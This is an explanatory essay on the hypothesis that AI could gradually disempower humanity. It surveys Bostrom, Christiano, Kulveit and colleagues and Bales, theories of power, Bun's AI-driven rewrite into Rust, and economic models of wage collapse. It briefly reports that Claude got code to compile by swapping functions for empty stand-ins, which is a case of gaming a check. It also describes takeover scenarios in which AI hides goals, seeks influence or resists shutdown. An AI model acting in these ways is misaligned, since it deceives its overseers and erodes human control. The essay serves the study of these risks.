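# What human disempowerment by AI means, whether it can be measured, and whether it is new

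## The claim that AI could leave people without influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their own societies step by step, as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing power. In this debate, disempowerment means losing the ability to act, to resist others' control or to influence shared decisions. That can happen without anyone dying or going hungry. In the milder versions of the hypothesis, most people live better than they do today but have less and less say over what happens next. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, introduced the term, but the worry behind it is more than twenty years older.

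AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential catastrophe as an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because of the second clause, a future in which everybody is alive and comfortable can still count as a catastrophe.

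### Sudden takeover and gradual loss

Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns a sudden takeover. In the usual scenario, an AI system acquires goals that conflict with human interests, hides them, and acts against people once it is too far ahead for anyone to stop it. A particular system is responsible, and the takeover happens at a particular moment, even if nobody sees it coming. The proposed defences are therefore to train systems to be honest and to test them for dangerous abilities before release.

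People could lose influence gradually, with no one actor to blame and no single moment when it happens. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches how this might go. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. These early adopters gain power, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs emerge only after this that the systems are optimising for measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

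In this sketch, no system lies and each one follows its instructions, so every system would pass a test for deception. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, since people can lose influence over a society even when every system in it does its job correctly. 80,000 Hours lists several objections to this conclusion, including that advanced AI systems, if they are safe in other respects, will help people notice and solve the problem.

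### How the idea developed

Two of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk matter here. A "bang" is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation continues to develop but slowly and irrevocably loses what people value, or ends up with only a tiny fraction of what it could have achieved.

The main whimper would result from competition. Machine intelligences, and human minds copied into computers, could reproduce almost instantly, so evolution among them would run far faster than biological evolution. The activities people value might not be economically productive. Those who spend part of their resources on unproductive things they care about, whom Bostrom calls "hobbyists", would lose ground to competitors who spend nothing on such things. If property rights were enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they own, but it would become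 a smaller and smaller fraction of the total. If enforcement were weaker, their possessions would shrink until the hobbyists died out. This outlines the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment 23 years before the paper that made it well known.

Bostrom's solution was to tax or otherwise handicap the non-hobbyists. This works only if everyone does it, so it may require a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. Bostrom offered the whole argument as a suggestive narrative, not a proof. The scenario is also far removed from ordinary politics, since the competitors are posthuman types dividing up colonised resources.

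*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sets the slow catastrophe in familiar institutions and rejects the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Later writers on gradual disempowerment took up the first of the essay's two parts. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasive messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no comparable way to measure success at helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it searches through vastly more strategies than people can.

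The measurable stand-ins then stop reflecting what people wanted. Police forces raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People spot and fix these problems for a time, but eventually the fixes become too complex for human reasoning and need machine learning too, which is also given easily measured goals. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The second part of the essay, "going out with a bang", describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure.

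Christiano's whimper differs from the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in two ways, though they are easily confused, especially when the essay is cited as an early warning. First, Christiano was describing what happens if alignment fails, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could occur even if it succeeds. Second, the slow phase in Christiano's version may not last long. In the comments under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies would ever seize control. Christiano accepted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and expected a forcible takeover to follow the slow phase fairly soon, perhaps within something like a year. Shulman also raised an objection that anyone who thinks partial disempowerment could last for decades has to answer. He doubted that it would be stable, because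 people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who had lost that power would go on to lose nearly everything.

A year later the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), named two conditions that resemble disempowerment. Under "human enfeeblement" people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI systems assist them with so much. Under "economic displacement" autonomous corporations come to run an economy that can sustain itself and expand without people. Humanity would then lose its "trade leverage", meaning that it would have nothing left to withhold: no labour that the corporations need and no custom that they would miss. (Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with having argued in 1951 that machines could get beyond human control.)

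For Critch and Krueger, however, both conditions matter because they could lead to human extinction. Enfeebled people might mismanage dangerous technologies, and a machine economy that nobody can influence might use up resources or emit waste until humans could not survive. Their report covers only extinction and deliberately leaves out futures in which people survive without flourishing. It also raises a difficulty with the word "alignment", which has an at least somewhat clear meaning when one AI system serves one person but a much less clear one when many systems serve many people.

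*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger also co-wrote, takes up that difficulty by applying the word to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a government aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They study the economy, states and culture, the last defined broadly to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Their central claim is that these systems have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation, and that AI may end this dependence. Humanity could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In July 2025 the six authors published a version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. It is a position paper that argues from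 mechanisms and precedents and reports no experiment.

### Relative, absolute and permanent disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people keep or improve their standard of living while their share of influence shrinks. For example, a family whose members have all lost their jobs to AI might live on a generous state payment and be able to buy more than before. But they could no longer protest by refusing to work, and their spending would be such a small part of the economy that few companies would plan around it. Kulveit and colleagues give a present-day cultural example. With modern tools, many Indigenous peoples in North America produce more elaborate art than ever and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in.

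Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even basic needs. The same family now cannot afford rent and electricity, because AI companies outbid households for land and energy. Total output may still be rising, and some things, such as entertainment, may be nearly free. The paper uses "absolute" more broadly when it discusses states, where the term also covers the loss of basic freedom. A well-fed citizen of an automated police state would be absolutely disempowered in this broader sense, but only relatively disempowered under the basic-needs test. The basic-needs test is easier to apply, and it keeps the question of poverty separate from the question of control.

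Disempowerment is permanent if people cannot get their influence back, and either of the other conditions could be permanent or temporary. A founder who sells the voting shares in a family firm may live very well on the proceeds but cannot buy back control if the buyer refuses to sell. People normally recover lost influence by striking, voting, protesting or withholding taxes. Humanity could be stuck like the founder if these methods stop working, as they do in the gradual scenario.

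The claim of existential catastrophe depends on permanence far more than on the other two terms. Bostrom classed even a worldwide dark age as an "endurable" risk, provided that it passes. By that standard, a relative loss of influence that voters could reverse in twenty years would be a serious political problem but not an existential one. Permanence is also the part of the claim with the least support. Kulveit and colleagues point out that no one has ever seen a society function without human participation. This explains why the danger is easy to overlook, but it also means that no historical case shows whether people could recover from it. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and adds that some futures in which benevolent AI systems are in charge might look like a utopia to the people living in them.

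### The public debate and the questions in dispute

For most of its history this discussion took place among a few philosophers and AI researchers, but by the autumn of 2026 it had reached the general news. On 19 October CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, an article by Shaun Raviv in which one researcher calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". A day later the technology site Futurism published Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026), which quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, as telling CBS, "I put gradual disempowerment on the very top of my list."

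The idea changed somewhat in Landymore's account, which illustrates it with students who let a chatbot do their thinking and an AI-planned hiking trip that left people stranded on a dangerous mountain. These are cases of individuals relying too heavily on a tool, which is closer to what Critch and Krueger meant by enfeeblement. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a loss of influence that could affect even people who think entirely for themselves, for example if their government no longer needed their taxes or consent.

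Writers disagree about what people would lose: their own judgement, their security against those who hold power over them, or humanity's collective control over its future. They also disagree about whether the loss can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues call for indicators of human influence, but concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point to measure against. Christiano had already listed "effective control over resources" as hard to measure, unlike wealth on paper. If he is right, the usual economic statistics could look excellent throughout a relative disempowerment.

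The remaining question is whether AI would start this loss or continue one already well under way. Kulveit and colleagues hold that earlier technologies always left people indispensable and that AI may not. Christiano was less sure that people living through the change would see the difference. He wrote that in the short term the forces taking control away from people look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, and that there would be "legitimate arguments" over whether the purposes of AI systems were really so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

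## What it means for people to lose power

Writers use "disempowerment" for very different losses. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives human extinction as an example, while others use the word for programmers who stop writing their own code. Political theory already has several accounts of power, and they give different answers about whether someone in a given situation has lost any. A recent software project illustrates these differences.

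### The rewriting of Bun

Bun is an open-source toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in the language Zig, and the AI company Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude translated it into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash.

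Sumner (2026) describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, Claude ran for most of 11 days, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak. One copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the fixes. Sumner spent about three hours planning with Claude, monitored the output, changed the instructions when something went wrong, and read much of the old and new code side by side. He merged the result once it had passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

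A 2026 forum post, *Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study*, calls Bun's rewrite "a good toy model of gradual disempowerment". Bun's developers once understood their code line by line. Later they left the typing to AI but still knew the language and its hidden assumptions. The post argues that even their supervision is now indirect, because tests and AI reviewers do most of it, and that many other programs depend on Bun. Some commenters disagreed. One thought people had gained power, since they could now change software on a scale that used to be impossible. Another saw only the old habit of pasting code from the website Stack Overflow without reading it.

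Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, makes a more practical objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He objects that Bun shipped a million lines of unreviewed code, relying on a test suite that had failed to catch the old version's bugs. That is a fair point about the tests, but the new version works. Sumner reports that it removed 128 old bugs and introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), all since fixed. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the tool. This doesn't settle whether the rewrite left anyone with less power.

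### Power over others and power to act

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), gave the classic definition of power-over: A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" the traffic to keep right has no power over the drivers, who would keep right anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road that they would have followed straight ahead does have power over them. Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

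$$M = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does } w) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not do } w)$$

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. If the professor politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is zero. The professor's power over the student therefore depends on the means he uses. This is why Dahl thought it almost useless to say that a president has power over Congress without adding what the power rests on, how the president uses it, which decisions it affects and by how much.

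Dahl also doubted that anyone could add such amounts together. In his example, a professor can get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam, and the local police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl saw only arbitrary ways to decide which of them has more power, because the cases differ in the number of people, in what they do and in the change in probability. If he was right, the claim that humanity's total power has fallen needs a good deal of explanation before anyone can test it.

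Another of Dahl's examples applies directly to AI advisers. The top officials of a company always comply when its president announces a policy, so the president seems to run the company. Then an investigator finds that the head of sales proposed every one of those policies first. A minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts might be in the same position as that president. Sumner was not. The rewrite was his idea, and he could correct Claude when it went astray. At one stage Claude was getting code to compile by replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner edited one instruction, and a few hours later this had stopped. (Strictly, Dahl's definition covers only relations among people, so in his terms Claude would be an instrument that Sumner used.)

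Other theorists begin with power-to, which is what a person is able to do, whether or not anyone else is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts Hanna Pitkin's point that the word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Peter Morriss developed the idea into a full theory in which power is a capacity that its owner may never use. Some philosophers treat power-over, the capacity to impose one's will on others, as one kind of power-to, but Pitkin thought the two were different concepts.

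Pamela Pansardi has objected to a sharp separation, arguing that people depend on one another for nearly everything they can do. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that this interdependence is important but says it is a fact about society that doesn't change the concept of ability. If Morriss is right, we have to check case by case whether one party's new abilities reduce anyone else's power, because the definition of power can't settle it.

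Morriss also distinguished "ability", roughly what a person could do in suitable conditions, from "ableness", what the person can do as things stand. A trained pilot without an aircraft has the ability to fly but not the ableness. By either standard the Bun team gained power-to while it had Claude, since Sumner says the team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand. Without Claude, the engineers would presumably keep their ability to program. Whether they could maintain roughly 780,000 lines of Rust on their own next week is a question about ableness. Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand such a literal translation. That is plausible but untested, because the team has gone on using Claude.

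In the same debate, Morriss calls it a fallacy to equate people's power with their resources. Keith Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if one measures those resources relative to other people's. By that measure, a household has lost power when AI companies outbid it for land, even if its income has risen.

### Power over what people want

Dahl's test takes people's wishes as given and looks at who gets their way. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that much power is exercised before a choice is made, through agenda control, which means deciding which options reach the people who choose. The theorist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power shapes what people believe and want, so that no conflict arises. Studies of situational disempowerment look for this kind of loss, in which a conversation with an AI system leaves someone with false beliefs or with value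 judgments that are not their own.

Lukes's account covers real cases that Dahl's misses, but it is hard to apply because contentment with different causes can look the same from outside. People who seem content may have had their wants shaped by others, may sincerely agree, may have lowered their hopes to what seemed possible, or may be pretending, as many people under slavery and serfdom did. An observer who says they are mistaken about their own interests needs evidence beyond their apparent contentment.

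Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that Claude manipulated him into the rewrite. He expected the rewrite to fail and changed his mind when much of an existing test suite began to pass, a result he could check. There is more reason to ask whether his employer influenced him, since he discloses that he works for Anthropic. The forum post suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the company wanted a showcase for its product.

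### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he used an example from Roman thought of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The slave is still unfree because he still has a master. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes Pettit's definition of domination: one person dominates another to the extent that the first has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other could make. The master's good character doesn't solve the problem, since the master could change. Only an outside check would help, such as a law that the master can't ignore.

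This view may find domination everywhere, because some group could always gang up on any given person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes one answer, which is to count only groups that are organised or ready to act together. Students could in principle drive their professor from the room, but a student who tried would not expect the others to join in. By contrast, if a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, each diner can expect the other diners and the staff to help throw him out. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues instead that a bare capacity to interfere is far too broad an idea, and that narrowing it leads back to counting actual interference, the view Pettit wanted to replace.

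A second dispute, over whether a system can dominate people, matters more for AI. Pettit and his follower Frank Lovett argue that only an agent or an organised group can dominate. Other philosophers think that a system can too. On one reading of Marx, the market dominates producers, who must make whatever is most profitable or lose their place to someone who will. The encyclopedia also mentions warehouse workers whose "boss" is an algorithm that sets their workload and cuts their hours, and who usually can't contest its decisions. Pettit's side replies that systems only give some people the means to dominate others, so a warehouse worker's complaint would be against the company.

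No single agent causes gradual disempowerment. If Pettit is right that only agents can dominate, an economy of competing firms that nobody steers dominates no one, however little influence people have in it. A defender of the hypothesis who wants to call gradual disempowerment domination must then either accept that systems can dominate or name the owners, officials or AI systems that hold the power.

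The Bun team does depend on the will of others. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely Orosz, 2026) reports that when Orosz met Sumner in San Francisco, the model behind the rewrite was unavailable because of US government export controls. Both the government and Anthropic could take the tool away. Whether either power is "arbitrary" in Pettit's sense depends on the legal checks on it. Both powers belong to people and institutions rather than to Claude.

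### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales applies these theories to AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, an April 2024 working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then lose any. He distinguishes three ways they might.

Bales defines domination as illegitimate power-over. The word "illegitimate" excludes, for example, a basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its good. Bales concentrates on power that AI systems actually use, because domination in Pettit's sense follows too easily from the starting assumption that AI systems run the army and the economy. Such systems would have the power to control people even if they never used it. Bales cites Robert Sparrow, who argues in *Friendly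 AI Will Still be our Master* that we should want to avoid even this unused power. Alignment work tries to give AI systems good intentions, so it would not remove this kind of domination unless it also left people able to overrule the systems.

Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody would have to be incapacitated or have a master, but humans would have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as "disempowerment", because the answer seems to depend partly on how bad it would be.

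If AI systems gain power, it does not follow that humans will probably lose it. Bales shows that this inference is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The premise that when one party gains power, another loses it is true of domination, which always has a victim. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal, and that kind of power is power-to. One party can gain power-to without taking anything from anyone else, and often others gain as well. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich while the patients recover their health.

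The conclusion could still be true, but it needs further premises. AI systems might use their new abilities to gain power over people, either to make them work or to stop them from shutting the systems down. This requires what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", in which AI systems are strong enough to control people but not so strong that human labour is worthless to them and human resistance is harmless. The argument also works best if force is more effective than trade. Bales doubts that force always would be, since people who are attacked may fight back with their own AI systems.

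Alternatively, AI systems might use up things that people need, such as land or raw materials. They could do that without controlling anyone, so no Goldilocks zone is necessary. A total loss is most likely if some systems have goals without limits, for which more resources are always better. Bales considers the existing arguments for such premises speculative and the matter unsettled.

All this concerns an active takeover by AI systems. Bales mentions a world that has become too complex for people to shape, but sets it aside. Bales also allows, in the notes, that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, but says that working this out would need a separate paper. Both possibilities are close to the gradual hypothesis. Bales's doubts about systems with limitless goals therefore do not count against Kulveit and colleagues,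 whose argument does not depend on such systems. The logical point does apply to them, so they too have to explain why people would lose anything when AI gains power. Their explanation is that institutions served people partly because they needed people.

The Bun rewrite fits none of Bales's three categories. Claude did not take illegitimate control of anyone, the engineers can still build good lives, and one toolkit hardly affects the course of civilisation. The forum post's argument depends on what would follow if the same thing happened to most software.

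### One person, most people, humanity

A claim about lost power can concern one person, most people or humanity as a whole, and one of these can lose power while another keeps or gains it. Bales's disenfranchisement applies only to humanity as a whole. If a single dictator used AI to decide everything, humanity would keep its influence in Bales's sense, because the decisions would still be human ones, but nearly every individual would have lost theirs. Conversely, if AI systems removed a cruel dictator and ran the country mildly, humans as a group would have less influence over that country, but most of the people living there might have far more control over their own lives.

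Gains for individuals can also add up to a loss for everyone. Once every politician has copied the first ones to use AI advisers, the early advantage is gone, and none of them can ignore the advice without being at a disadvantage. A reader of the Bun post had something like this in mind in replying that "all gradual disempowerment is local empowerment". So a gain for Sumner doesn't prove that there is no problem. But it isn't evidence of a collective loss either, because we would expect the same gain if there were no problem.

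Another reader supplied the missing step, arguing that software companies can no longer keep watch over how their own programs fit together because they are in a power struggle with rivals that have already handed their programming to AI. This claim is about a whole industry, so one project can't do much to confirm it, especially when the project's owner is an AI company with its own reasons for using AI.

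### Compared with what?

Saying that people will lose control implies that they have it now. In an online exchange about the hypothesis, one participant tried to make this precise by asking whether something would happen if everyone wanted it. If all of humanity wanted a particular data centre switched off, it would be. If only a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy wanted this, they might not get it, because the company has legal protections and the procedures take time. The participant thought that even a supermajority probably could not do it reliably and certainly could not do it quickly.

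This is a problem for the hypothesis, because if power means that the majority gets its way, people often lack it already, and AI can't take away what they don't have. Another participant argued that supermajorities do have power. When most voters care strongly about something, most members of Congress have a reason to vote for it, the president probably agrees too, and laws can do a lot. The participant added that when a supermajority fails, it tends to be because powerful people are outside it, which shows that power is unequal among people but is little evidence about humanity as a whole. The first participant replied that most humans have still lost control, and that politicians often don't want what voters want. It is also disputed whether this loss is an old trend.

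Much of the disagreement goes away once each test is matched to a level. The majority test is about most people, and failing it is not always a bad thing: the rules that stop a majority from closing a company overnight also protect an unpopular newspaper. The unanimity test is about humanity as a whole. At present humanity passes it almost automatically, because "everyone" includes the data centre's owners, its technicians and the police, so nobody is left to refuse. The result could change if data centres, power stations and police forces ran without human staff. (Between a bare majority and everyone there are many possible groups, and mathematical work on "decisive coalitions" asks which of them are enough to settle a decision.)

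A different reply in the same discussion was about what humanity needs to control. A person is autonomous if they run their own affairs, and a state is sovereign if it governs its own territory. Neither has to run the world. On this view, humanity could likewise avoid disempowerment by governing a human civilisation with plenty of resources, even if AI systems ran a much larger one around it. The people in Bales's galaxy example would then have lost nothing essential.

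That seems right about daily life, but a small country can govern itself only as long as its neighbours let it. Bales suggests that AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care about people, or because people have weapons that would deter an attack. Only the weapons would be the kind of outside check that Pettit asks for.

The size of a loss of power can depend heavily on the baseline it is measured against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's residents used to decide 60 of every 100 planning questions, and decide 40 after the council brings in AI planners. Compared with the past, they have lost 20. Property developers were gaining influence anyway, so without AI the residents would have ended up with 45, and compared with that they have lost 5. A fair system would give them 80, which makes the loss 40.

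| Baseline | Residents' decisions under the baseline | Their decisions now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| The present without AI | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| An ideal | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The residents have lost 20 decisions, AI is responsible for 5 of them, and they are 40 short of what they ought to have. Blaming AI requires the middle row, which is the hardest to fill in because nobody can observe what the town would have been like without AI. Dahl's phrase "would not otherwise do" requires this kind of comparison, and so does Bales's definition of disenfranchisement as a loss of whatever influence humanity would otherwise have had. Pettit's standard is closer to an ideal, since it counts someone born into slavery under a kind master as unfree even though that person has lost nothing compared with the past.

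For Bun, the forum post uses the past as its baseline, so the result depends on the period chosen. Developers have lost a lot of direct knowledge since the years when they wrote every line, but much less since April 2026, because even before Anthropic bought the project, an account run by Claude was contributing more changes to Bun than any human. Sumner says that without the rewrite, the team would have kept fixing the same kinds of bugs forever. Kelley compares Bun with an ideal in which developers put in the time to find and remove their bugs, and says it had fallen well short of that long before AI wrote any of the code.

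### Delegation that people choose

People often hand decisions to others, and usually they are better off for it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car does the rest. It couldn't work as a taxi if the passenger had to specify every action, and it has to avoid accidents too quickly to consult anyone. Chai and Railton add that this autonomy reduces human control and brings its own risks. Still, the passenger gets where they wanted to go, so it would be odd to say they have lost power.

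People can still lose power when they consent to giving it up, though. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will lose control because they "voluntarily grant" AI systems more and more power. The choice also often affects people who didn't make it. Bun's developers chose the rewrite, but most users of programs built on Bun didn't know it was happening.

A more informative question is whether people can take the power back. Besides having the formal right to do so, they have to notice that something has gone wrong, find someone else who can do the work, and be able to afford the switch. The corporate board in 80,000 Hours's sketch still had the right to overrule its AI systems but could not afford to.

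None of the theories above gives a reason to call a delegation a loss of power if it is informed and easy to reverse. The delegator can do more than before and can still overrule the delegate. As reversal gets harder, the delegator first loses power in Pettit's sense, because they now depend on the goodwill of whoever supplies the service. They may not lose power in Dahl's or Morriss's sense until the supplier makes a demand or withdraws the service.

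The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, took the Bun rewrite as proof that programming languages no longer lock anyone in. He said Bun could probably move to any language in a week or two, so it could drop Rust just as easily. This is true only for a team with access to AI like the model Sumner used, so the team can reverse its choice of Rust much more easily than its reliance on AI.

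People who dislike the change can stay on version 1.3.14, the last one in Zig, or copy its open-source code and develop it themselves if they can find programmers willing to do the work. The team has relied more on Claude since the rewrite. An automated tool now searches parts of Bun for bugs around the clock and sends what it finds to Claude. Claude writes the fixes, and people still review them.

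## The view that AI breaks with the past because people stop being needed

Employers and governments have usually had more power than the people who worked for them, but they also depended on those people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people at all. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He and his co-authors think AI could be the first technology to end this dependence.

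### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures do a fair job of giving people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through things like voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
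3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they may be unable to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

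Half of the claims are only about what "may" happen, so the argument is not a proof. Someone could accept every claim before the last and still expect people to notice the drift and stop it.

The rest of this view depends on implicit influence, which people have because institutions need their cooperation. A government that wants to confiscate its opponents' savings needs clerks to find the accounts, lawyers to draft the orders and police to enforce them. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. They rarely have to, because ministers don't usually give orders they expect their staff to ignore. An automated administration would remove this obstacle without any change in the law.

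Explicit influence would weaken too, because it depends on the implicit kind. An election changes something only if officials and soldiers act on the result. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers' labor, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money that companies want. Most households get that money from wages.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, so people were still needed for the rest. A power loom wove cloth, but people still had to build it, tend it and sell the cloth, and weavers who lost their jobs could look for work that no machine could do. AI could take over that other work as well. The usual objection is that new technology also creates new kinds of jobs, but Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old mental operations. A "prompt engineer", for example, decides what output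 is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People could do all those things long before the job existed, and a machine that can do each of them can do the new job too.

### Why people would hand over the work

Competition would push institutions to replace people even if nobody wanted it. In Duvenaud's example, once machines perform surgery better than people, a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge will look as irresponsible as one that lets a child operate. Society might prefer to keep people in important jobs, but each hospital, company and ministry makes its own choice, and those that keep people fall behind those that replace them.

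This could happen suddenly in some industries. In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can make the all-machine firms cheaper and drive every all-human firm out of business at once.

Many economists would object that people can always find some work because of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of dealing with people could outweigh the gain. For example, companies would not hire 12-year-olds for important work even at a dollar an hour, though the law also forbids it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, made a point that seems stronger, that machines might eventually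 do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed a person. Comparative advantage would still guarantee people a wage above zero, but that wage could be too low to live on.

It also doesn't guarantee bargaining power, which depends on what an employer loses when a worker leaves. In a hypothetical case, a clerk whose work would cost $60,000 a year to replace can ask for quite a lot. If an AI system can do the same work for $600 a year, the clerk can hardly win more than that by threatening to quit, however skilled they are.

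### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh model how this might look across a whole economy. They divide all work into very small tasks, which differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computing power, and that limit rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

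At first, automation raises wages. Machines produce more and more of the automated part of the work, and the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. As those tasks dwindle, however, the whole workforce crowds into them, and labour stops being scarce. With $K$ units of capital (machines, buildings and so on) and $L$ units of labour, this happens when the automated share of tasks, $\Phi$, reaches

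$$\Phi = \frac{K/L}{1 + K/L}$$

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond it, some people have to do tasks that machines also do, so everyone's wage falls to what a machine would earn. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with that ratio of capital to labour and tasks that are very poor substitutes for one another, their equations give these results:

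| Share of tasks automated | Total output | Wage | Share of output paid to labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by about 85% while the automated share rises by only nine percentage points. Output never falls. If the real economy behaves like this, neither decades of rising wages nor a long list of tasks that AI still can't do is evidence that people will continue to be needed.

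The table holds capital fixed. In reality, the profits from automation would pay for more machines, which would make labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up indefinitely. When machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages also collapse, but after about nine years investment catches up and they start to grow again.

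That recovery is relevant to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed before machines could do everything, people might become scarce and valuable again, at least as workers. Korinek and Suh also find that a society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that competition makes it hard to keep those jobs reserved.

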